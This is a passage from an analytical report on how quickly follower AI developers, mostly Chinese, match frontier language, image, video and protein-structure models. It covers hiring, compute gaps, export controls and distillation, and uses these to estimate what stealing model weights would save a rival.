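Tech Buzz China tracks researchers at ten leading Chinese developers and finds that DeepSeek's core team trained entirely in China. The most common foreign link across the ten is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing and employs mostly Chinese researchers. Know-how also moves between Chinese companies, and former DeepSeek staff now lead work at ByteDance and Xiaomi. At least five senior people returned to China from American labs or Microsoft Research Asia in 2025 and 2026. They may have brought more recent know-how than all the one-year visitors combined.

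Hiring also helps American followers. In 2025, Meta's new AI lab recruited its first staff largely from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was two months behind the frontier. Meta also has enormous compute, so hiring alone doesn't explain the small gap.

### What the job advertisements show

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) examines vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their technical jobs required an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 years at leading American labs. Counting only postings that state a figure raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years, which narrows the gap. Nearly a fifth of the engineering vacancies were for students and recent graduates.

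A new graduate brings little inside knowledge of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the advertisements are consistent with companies mostly training their own staff. They don't rule out a few important transfers, because companies often recruit senior researchers privately. Wu and colleagues also didn't try to measure how much know-how new employees bring.

The postings do show that the leading American labs are more concentrated in one city than their Chinese rivals. About 85% of the American labs' jobs are in San Francisco. In China, Beijing appears in 63% of the postings, with most of the rest in Hangzhou and Shanghai. Informal exchanges of the kind von Hippel describes are easier when rivals work in the same city, which helps the American leaders keep up with each other.

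### Knowing that it can be done

A follower can benefit from learning which research direction led to a breakthrough, even without learning the details. Suppose ten directions look equally promising, but only one works and each takes two months to test. A lab that tests them one after another needs 11 months on average to find the right one, while a lab that knows which one worked for a rival needs only the two months to test it.

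Those nine months are close to the most time such a hint could save in this example. It would save less for a lab with enough chips to test several directions at once, and nothing for a lab that had already picked the right one. DeepSeek was between these extremes when OpenAI announced o1, because it had already tried reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The effect is hard to measure because news of a breakthrough usually reaches rivals along with other information. OpenAI's announcement came with charts, examples of reasoning and a model that anyone could put questions to, and its staff may already have talked to friends at other companies. The academics who came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months knew that it worked and also knew the outline of its design.

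Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1-style reasoning within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, published recipes and new hires can't easily explain it, because two weeks is too short to benefit from either. But Anthropic may have been working on the same idea for months, in which case it learned little from the announcement.

### Do leaders gain just as much?

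Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. To do that, copying would have to help followers much more than it helps leaders, who copy too. Leaders can use DeepSeek's published methods with more chips than DeepSeek has. Researchers move to the leaders as well as away from them.

Pay is one reason researchers stay in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The 87 researchers who stayed are consistent with this explanation, although Sheehan and Zhuang didn't ask them why they stayed.

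This is a good argument against expecting followers to overtake the leaders. It is less useful for estimating how long they need to match a particular model, which determines the value of a theft. Suppose a leader and a follower start work on the next level of capability at the same time, and would need 18 and 24 months. If shared methods cut both times by a third, they finish after 12 and 16 months. The lag falls from six months to four, even though both benefited in the same proportion.

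The lag would stay at six months if sharing saved both sides the same number of months, and it would grow if the leader saved more. But once the leader has released its model, anything the follower learns about reaching that level can only shorten the time it still needs to match the model. The leader may use the follower's papers to move further ahead, which makes the next model harder to match but doesn't delay the follower in matching this one.

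### If publication or migration fell

Mansfield's averages can be used to estimate roughly how much time all this help saves. A copier that needs 70% of the original development time saves 5.4 months on an eighteen-month project. If it could learn nothing from others, it would lag by about 5.4 months more, and a theft would save it about that much more time. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because the 48 products varied so much.

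More secrecy at the leading American labs would probably slow followers only a little, because those labs already publish so little about how they train their best models. A retreat from open weights would slow them much more. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, a government relying on open-weight models in early December 2026 would have had to use Amazon's Ergo, which was almost three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stealing a closed model would have saved that government almost three more months.

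Developers change their minds about openness. Meta's chief executive argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward, but the company later kept its Muse Spark model closed. Baidu defended closed models for years, then released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed.

The share of Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States already seems to be falling. In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. By 2022, Chinese-born researchers made up nearly half of the authors sampled, and American institutions employed 42% of the whole sample. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of the top researchers at American organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities. If these figures describe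 the same sample, only about a third of the Chinese-born authors were working in the United States.

If fewer Chinese students go to America, fewer can later bring know-how back, which might lengthen Chinese developers' lag. But the effect would be slow, since researchers with Chinese doctorates who go abroad typically return after seven to ten years, according to Tech Buzz China. American labs would lose recruits much sooner, and if that slowed progress at the frontier, Chinese developers would have less catching up to do.

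## How far does a shortage of computing power slow a follower?

A follower can learn how to build a better model from papers, open weights and new staff, but it still needs chips to train one. By a simple calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 15 months behind. The best Chinese developers are only about four to seven months behind on most tests, although new American export controls may widen the gap in 2027.

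### How unequal the two sides are

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Parrack estimates a much lower ratio of 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. The choice of companies probably explains part of the difference, since MiniMax and Zhipu are far smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance.

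When one developer spends ten times as much as another, the gap in the size of each model's training run may also be smaller than tenfold. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so the richer developer may use much of its extra compute to test more ideas.

Chinese developers have got around American chip controls partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that such chips were decisive for Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required a licence to supply American chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

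A limit of 750 H100s is low for training. An H100 typically delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a training run. At that speed, 750 of them would need five months to repeat all of R1's training and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At $7.19 an hour, the late-November rental price for one type of Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 21 million chip-hours, or very roughly 7 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot may have lost enough compute for a very large training run.

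### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose the leader trains a model with F operations and the follower can afford only F/G. Better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level g-fold each year, so after t years a developer needs F/gᵗ. The follower catches up when it can afford that amount:

*F/gᵗ = F/G, so t = ln G / ln g*

With G = 10 and g = 6, the lag t is 2.30/1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If distillation lets the follower use a third of the compute, the gap falls to 3.3-fold and the lag to eight months.

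The follower's own compute usually grows too. If it grows h-fold a year, the formula becomes:

*t = ln G / ln(g × h)*

| Growth in the follower's compute | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation saves a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 months | 8.1 months |
| Doubles each year | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| 4.2-fold each year | 8.6 | 4.5 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of how fast training compute grows, a rate that a developer under export controls may not be able to match.

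Because the formula uses logarithms, the lag grows slowly as the compute gap widens. Widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds 4.6 months if the follower's compute stays flat, and 2.6 months if it grows 4.2-fold a year. If the gap stays tenfold, the lag stays constant.

The most doubtful assumption is that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. With flat compute, each month of delay adds a month to the lag. Mansfield found that rivals in older industries took about a year to learn in detail how a new product worked, and a delay that long would lengthen a 15-month lag to 27 months. The formula also assumes that methods help small training runs as much as large ones, and that both sides devote their compute to the same skills.

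### How fast do methods improve?

The estimate of g = 6 comes from Ho and colleagues, who model a language model's capability as:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

In this equation, k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

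This is a weak foundation for a precise forecast. Each family has only four models, and the resulting estimates of g range from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50. The table shows how much the choice matters for a tenfold gap, with no distillation and no growth in the follower's compute:

| Estimate of g | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low end for models with the most efficient methods | 25 months |
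| 6 | Central estimate for the most capable models | 15 |
| 9 | Central estimate for models with the most efficient methods | 13 |
| 20 | Most capable models, with k from Llama 3.1 alone | 9 |
| 60 | *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 7 |

The highest figure, from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, covers the follower's actual task of reaching a level that someone else has already reached. But a reader objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes it easy for later models to match them with much less compute.

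This objection seems right, and Llama 3.1 405B also shows that followers don't always have the best methods. If g were 6, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in July 2024 with about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta used about 20 times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was only somewhat better than GPT-4.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a reason to doubt that past progress will continue. It attributes much of the improvement to the switch to the Transformer in 2017–2018 and a correction in 2022 to the balance between model size and training data. This is a bigger problem for estimates that go back to the 2010s than for the work of Ho and colleagues, because the notable models they list date from March 2023 or later, after both changes.

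Some methods also help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a follower with a tenth of the larger run's compute still gets a 3.1-fold saving. If every method behaved this way, the 15-month lag would grow to about 19 months.

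Developers also need chips to test new methods, so a shortage slows the search for them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect by making algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute. A chip shortage therefore slows a follower in two ways if it must discover methods itself, but slows it much less if it can copy them from a leader with plenty of chips.

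### What Anthropic disclosed about its own training

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) offers new evidence that methods matter a great deal. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times GPT-4's total and less than three times Llama 3.1 405B's. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

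backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, used more. The disclosure therefore doesn't establish how much compute a follower would need to match the best Claude.

Some of the progress needed little or no improvement in pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A follower that had a decent base model and knew the right methods could make similar gains without a larger pre-training run.

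A well-funded follower can complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used in 2024 could do it in about six months. Knowing how to turn that much computing power into a frontier model is harder. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their training data. If Anthropic is right, its methods have not spread to every developer.

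Anthropic also acts as though it has methods worth hiding. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. This is evidence against the assumption that followers learn everything immediately, and it suggests their lag should be longer than the simple formula predicts.

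### Why are followers closer than 15 months?

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute. Chinese open-weight models in 2026 have mostly trailed by four to seven months. If g is 6 and followers' compute grows 4.2-fold a year, those lags correspond to only a three- to sevenfold gap in effective compute.

Distillation could account for this, since cutting the compute a follower needs to a third turns a tenfold gap into a 3.3-fold one. But a smaller compute gap could also account for it, since Parrack's ratio of 3.5 gives a lag of 4.7 months without distillation. We therefore can't tell from the observed lags how much distillation helps without knowing how much compute each side puts into its models.

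Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are. On private benchmarks, Ihle and colleagues found a lag of eight to ten months, which corresponds to a nine- to fifteenfold gap in computing power, in line with Epoch AI's comparison of spending. On those tests, followers may have made up for their lack of chips only by waiting for better methods and more compute.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

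Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference and compete at the frontier. It has doubts about distillation and copying, and it doesn't expect these developers to find new methods faster than those with more compute. Developers with plenty of compute can run more experiments, and they produced many of the biggest advances, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

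A shortage of chips may also help a follower innovate. It forces the developer to be efficient, and the developer loses less if a risky idea fails in a small training run than a leader would in a huge one. DeepSeek developed its memory-saving attention method and its GRPO algorithm while short of chips. Epoch AI itself doesn't rule out that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a poorer lab compete.

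Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this case, because a frontier model evidently needs less training compute than outsiders had assumed. backslashN fears that developers with modest, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may already be able to. But these developers would need Anthropic's methods, which Anthropic found using a research budget far larger than the cost of any single training run.

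Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right about competing for first place, but it is compatible with a short lag.

### Will the lag widen?

Forecasts of a wider lag became more common in November 2026. The figure of up to nine months that Ahmed reported probably comes from an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers. According to The News International, they estimated in October that their lag of roughly three to six months could reach nine if they lost all access to distillation. They made this estimate before the new chip rule took effect.

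The estimate is plausible. If methods and the follower's compute improve at the rates used above, a follower that needed about two to five times as much compute would take an extra three to six months to catch up. That matches Epoch AI's view that distillation saves compute several-fold. But American developers would have to block distillation completely to cause the full delay, and so far they haven't.

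The chip rule may matter more. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals would increase the average lag even if new models were just as close to the frontier at release. For example, if each model starts two months behind and falls another month behind every month until the next release, the average lag is five months with a six-month interval and eight months with a 12-month interval.

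That calculation leaves out smaller updates and other developers. Moonshot improved Kimi K3 within about three months through further post-training. Z.ai (Zhipu) has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better defences against distillation. But on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

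American developers may also speed up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers, so its lead could grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. This hasn't clearly happened yet. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's measure of pre-training quality has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did in 2022–2025, but general capability hasn't sped up to match.

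Predictions about this gap go out of date quickly. In April, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who suspected that the gap was widening. By July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) was reporting that it was narrowing. Even so, the gap seems more likely than not to grow by two or three months during 2027, because the new rule removes compute that Chinese developers were using, and Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to replace it within a year.

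Tighter chip controls would also make stolen weights more valuable, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as GLM-5.5 would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s. A data centre with 750 H100s could run many copies of a stolen model of that size, but it could not train a comparable model quickly enough to be useful.

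## How fast were image, video and protein-structure models matched?

Close rivals to leading image and video models have usually appeared within about four months, roughly as fast as for language models in 2026. Open-weight video models took longer at first, needing a year to match OpenAI's Sora. In protein-structure prediction, academics came close to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in under eight months, but two years after AlphaFold 3 came out, one of its best-known copies was still less accurate.

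### Images

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, in April 2022 and admitted users from a waiting list. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in late August, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI didn't drop its waiting list until the end of September, about a month after anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

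Users judged those early models mostly by eye. Now there are websites called arenas, where voters see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one without knowing which model made it. The votes give each model an Elo rating, a system devised for chess. A model rated d points above another should win this share of their contests:

*expected share = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A lead of 18 points means winning 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

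| Leading model | Follower | Lag | How the two compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months | Similar, by eye |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.5 months | Similar, by eye |
| GPT Image 1.5, December 2025 | Nano Banana 2, February 2026 | 2 months | Follower ahead, 1280 to 1248 |
| GPT Image 2, April 2026 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0, August 2026 | 4 months | Follower slightly behind, 1153 to 1171 |

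OpenAI lost its early lead in image generation. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an early ranking in which Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3 were well ahead of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 HD, which barely beat an open-source model, Playground v2.5. By February 2026 OpenAI was narrowly first again. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* rates GPT Image 1.5 at 1248 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image at 1237. Google then took the lead with Nano Banana 2, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*.

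GPT Image 2 was harder to match. In June it was rated 1339 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, while the third-placed model had 1265 and the best open-weight model 1230. At those ratings, voters would prefer it to the best open-weight model about 65% of the time. In the leaderboard's autumn edition, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was within 18 points of it, close enough for the error margins to overlap. By then, however, OpenAI had released GPT Image 2.5, which was rated 24 points above GPT Image 2.

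Ratings from different dates or different sites are not comparable. GPT Image 2's rating fell from 1339 in June to 1171 in the autumn, although the model had not got worse, because the ratings are relative and the site that publishes them had changed the scale. At the end of November, the highest-ranked Chinese image model on Arena was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, in eleventh place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

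### Sora and its first rivals

OpenAI showed videos made by Sora in February 2024 but didn't release the model to the public until December. Several competitors launched in between. Alibaba's report on its open-weight model, *Wan* (2025), lists their launch dates and their scores on VBench, an automated test of 16 aspects of video quality. Sora scored 84.3.

| Model | Access | Date | Months after Sora's demonstration | VBench |
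|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Closed | June 2024 | 4 | 81.9 |
| Runway Gen-3 | Closed | June 2024 | 4 | 82.3 |
| MiniMax Hailuo | Closed | September 2024 | 7 | 83.4 |
| HunyuanVideo | Open-weight | December 2024 | 10 | 83.2 |
| Wan 14B | Open-weight | February 2025 | 12 | 86.2 |

The Chinese video company Kuaishou released Kling, a comparable product, to the public six months before Sora was available. But neither Kling nor Gen-3 scored as high as Sora, so four months is how long it took to release a usable rival, not an equal one.

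Tencent's HunyuanVideo was the first open-weight video model with a good claim to match the closed ones. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports a test in which 60 professional evaluators judged videos made from 1,533 prompts. HunyuanVideo had the highest overall satisfaction rate, at 41.3%, compared with 37.7% for the best closed Chinese model in the test and 27.4% for Gen-3. Its lead came mainly from better motion, since Gen-3 scored slightly higher on visual quality. Tencent did not include Sora in the test. Two months earlier, *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) had found a significant gap between open and closed video models.

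Alibaba's evidence that Wan beat Sora is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on how the scores are weighted. On Alibaba's own test, Wan-Bench, Wan scored 0.724 and Sora 0.700. Those totals are averages of 14 measures, which Alibaba weighted using more than 5,000 human comparisons. An unweighted average gives 0.715 for Wan and 0.717 for Sora.

| Measure | Sora | Wan 14B |
|---|---|---|
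| Large movements | 0.482 | 0.415 |
| Avoiding distorted people | 0.786 | 0.691 |
| Imitating artistic styles | 0.606 | 0.328 |
| Placing objects correctly | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Camera control | 0.380 | 0.527 |
| Following instructions about actions | 0.721 | 0.860 |

It is safer to call Wan level with Sora than ahead of it. Wan followed instructions better, but Sora was better at movement and style. Human evaluators preferred Wan to Runway's model in 68% of comparisons, but preferred it to three unnamed Chinese models in only 44% to 49%.

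Wan came out 12 months after OpenAI demonstrated Sora, but less than three months after Sora's public release. To estimate how much time a thief could have gained, the lag should be counted from the demonstration, because OpenAI already had a working model in February 2024. A government that relied on open-weight models could have gained about a year at most by stealing Sora then. Alibaba presumably compared Wan with the public version of Sora, since Wan-Bench required 1,035 videos from each model. If the February version was worse, open-weight developers would have matched it sooner.

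### Video in 2026

Recent video rankings also use Elo ratings, from Artificial Analysis' June 2026 *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and its August *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. In the second, models animate a given picture. Both leaderboards date models only by month, so each lag could be off by almost a month.

| Leading model | Follower | Starting from | Ratings (leader, follower) | Lag |
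|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro, September 2025 | Vidu Q3 Pro, January 2026 | Text | 1072, 1079 | 4 months |
| Seedance 2.0, March 2026 | HappyHorse-1.0, April 2026 | Text | 1211, 1211 | 1 month |
| Seedance 2.0, March 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Picture | 1191, 1182 | 2 months |
| Seedance 2.0, March 2026 | MiniMax H3 (open-weight), July 2026 | Picture | 1191, 1184 | 4 months |

In video, unlike in language, a Chinese company led and Google was one of the followers. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was the leading model in spring 2026. Alibaba's HappyHorse matched it at generating video from text after only a month, but an updated HappyHorse was 85 points behind at animating pictures.

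Open-weight video models caught up suddenly. In June the best of them, LTX-2.3 Fast, had a rating of 976, well below that of Sora 2 Pro, which OpenAI had released the previous September. The backward-looking lag was therefore at least nine months. But in July MiniMax matched Seedance 2.0 at animating pictures, so the forward-looking lag was four months. Anyone who had used the backward-looking figure to value a theft of Seedance would have been badly wrong.

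The Decoder reports that the downloadable H3 lacks two parts that MiniMax's own service has, one that produces high-resolution (2K) video and one that prepares complicated prompts, so people who run H3 themselves get at most 768p. The August rating may therefore slightly overstate the downloadable model's quality. But in late November Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* gave the 768p version a rating of 1159, still far above the 939 of LTX-2.5 Fast, the best model from the previous open-weight leader. Pika H3 Flex, which appears from its name to derive from H3, was second with 1124. The small open-weight lag depends on one developer, as it does with Moonshot in language.

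H3's licence allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue, and MiniMax excludes some regions altogether because of copyright problems with generated video. A large film studio might therefore have to wait longer for an open-weight model it may use than a government that ignores licences.

By November the rankings disagreed about who was ahead:

- On Artificial Analysis's ratings, at least one open-weight model was in the top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).
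- Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video lists on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. In the middle of the month, IT之家 had Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh place on Arena and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in eighth.
- On the Chinese SuperCLUE test, H3 had come first in October with 71.46, compared with 67.38 for Google's previous version, as 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports. But SuperCLUE gave zero for any task that a model's content rules or length limits stopped it from completing, which lowered the scores of Google's model and Seedance 2.5.

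OpenAI, which had started the race in AI video, shut Sora down in the first half of 2026 because the product was struggling commercially, according to 王's *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (2026). 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was preparing to bring Sora back in November.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Researchers compare shape-prediction programs in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Entrants receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, so they can't look up the answers.

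CASP's main score, GDT_TS, measures how much of a predicted chain lies close to its true position. P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of where they should be, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on:

*GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4*

At the CASP14 protein-structure prediction contest in November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had an average score of 85.1. The best score at the previous contest was 65.7, according to *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 for about 70% of the proteins, a level that *Where to From Here?* describes as at least as accurate as experiments.

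DeepMind outlined its method at the conference but hadn't yet published it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, describe how academics worked from that outline. They knew, for example, that AlphaFold 2 compared a protein with related sequences from other species, and that it passed information back and forth between those sequences and a map of distances within the protein. They tried many ways of combining these ideas. Their best design, RoseTTAFold, added a third track that processed the protein's three-dimensional shape alongside the sequences and the distance map.

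| Date | Event | Months after CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | DeepMind presents AlphaFold 2's results | 0 |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold enters CAMEO, a continuous blind test | 5.5 |
| 15 July 2021 | Both teams' papers come out | 7.5 |

RoseTTAFold beat every other server on CAMEO's 69 medium and hard proteins over the following five weeks. On the CASP14 proteins, it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly more accurate than the contest's other leading entries. In a separate set of 693 protein segments linked to disease or of special interest to researchers, over a third of RoseTTAFold's predictions received high confidence scores. On CASP14 proteins, predictions with scores that high had an average error of 2.6 ångströms.

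Baek and colleagues suspected that hardware partly explained the remaining gap. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card, after an initial search of about an hour and a half.

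Although RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2, its predictions helped researchers work out four protein structures from X-ray data they had previously been unable to interpret. For someone who needed only that accuracy, stealing AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 would have saved at most five and a half months, or seven and a half if they had to wait for the public release.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in mid-2021, so a stolen copy would have given someone who needed the model's full accuracy a head start of at most seven or eight months, even if no rival had ever caught up.

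### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. DeepMind at first let outsiders use it only through a website. In November 2024 it released the code for non-commercial use, but it still controls who gets the weights. *Blitz* (2026), which speeds up part of AlphaFold 3, directs readers to DeepMind for the weights because its developers are not allowed to share them.

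Those restrictions gave others a reason to build their own versions:

| Follower | Developer | Date | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | Academics at MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 |

Protenix, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 are mainly attempts to reproduce AlphaFold 3's design and training, according to *Protenix-Mini+* (2025). They perform similarly on some measures and less so on others. For example, all three score between 0.830 and 0.840 on one measure, but on another Protenix scores 0.795, Boltz-1 0.724 and Chai-1 0.692.

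The copies can score similarly to one another and still fall short of the original. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) concludes that AlphaFold 3 is still better at predicting protein structure than the Boltz models, even when the Boltz models use simple physical rules to correct their predictions. Boltz-2, from June 2025, has the advantage that it can also estimate how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

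The value of stealing AlphaFold 3 therefore depends heavily on who the thief is. An academic could get AlphaFold 3 legally after six months. A drug company couldn't use DeepMind's release commercially, but it could use Boltz-1 from almost the same time. If the company needed AlphaFold 3's full accuracy and relied on Boltz instead of stealing the model, it would still have been waiting two years later.

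### Why some fields are easier to copy

| | Images | Video | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large public collections, plus private ones | Partly private, costly to prepare | Mainly a public database |
| Published methods | Many open models to build on | Some leaders secretive, followers open | Outlined at a conference, then published |
| Usual test | Blind votes | Blind votes and automated scores | Predictions of unpublished structures |
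| Main obstacle for followers | Quality at the top end | Data and compute | Last part of the accuracy |

Training data is the clearest difference. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, as *Artificial Intelligence* notes. Any follower could use the same archive. Video developers have to collect and clean their own material. Alibaba trained Wan on billions of images and videos, some from its own copyrighted collections, and discarded about half of its initial material in the first round of filtering. *The Dawn of Video Generation* names data collection, data labelling and computing power as areas where open video models were furthest behind.

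Collecting a leader's outputs also helps a follower less in video than in language. Alibaba found that generated images could make a model significantly worse even when they made up less than 10% of the training data, so it trained a program to remove them. Video developers do use AI models to describe their clips, which saves a great deal of human labour without copying a rival's videos.

Training can be cheap once the first open models exist. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) reports that its developers trained a video model for about $200,000, a fifth to a tenth of their estimates for comparable models. The model came within 0.69 percentage points of Sora on VBench, while an earlier version was 4.52 points behind. The developers started from Flux, an open image model with 11 billion parameters, and did most of the training on low-resolution videos because training at the higher resolution was 40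 times slower. The $200,000 covers one complete training run, but not earlier experiments or what others spent developing Flux.

This helps explain why open-weight video followed open-weight images. HunyuanVideo's developers blamed slow progress in video partly on the lack of a strong open video model like those for images, and they too began by training on images. Each open release then made the next one easier. Open-Sora's developers, for instance, also started with the part of HunyuanVideo that compresses video.

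Published methods helped rivals most in protein structure. RoseTTAFold's developers learned five main design ideas from DeepMind's talk but still needed months of experiments. DeepSeek was in a similar position after OpenAI announced o1. AlphaFold 3's followers had a full paper and built working copies in four to eight months, but they evidently still lacked something they needed to match it.

Good tests make measurements of the lag more reliable, though they don't necessarily make followers faster. CASP and CAMEO check predictions against structures that entrants haven't seen, so there is little argument about whether RoseTTAFold had matched AlphaFold 2. Arena votes record which video people prefer, so a model can win on style while making more mistakes. Whether Sora and Wan were level depended on how much weight Alibaba gave to each skill.

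Of the three, video models are the most similar to frontier language models. Followers need large amounts of compute and private data, leading developers keep their weights and much of their method secret, and the tests are open to dispute. The main practical difference is size. H3 has 33 billion parameters and could fit on a single H100 chip at one byte per parameter, so a thief could set up a stolen model of that size much faster than a large language model.

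Of the three fields, protein structure is the least similar to language, because the data is public, the tests are blind and DeepMind eventually gave away much of what a thief would have wanted. RoseTTAFold's lag of under eight months is therefore a poor guide to how long rivals would need to match a closed language model whose developer shares neither its data nor its methods, even though the lags in language look similar.

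## What did the LLaMA and Miqu leaks change?

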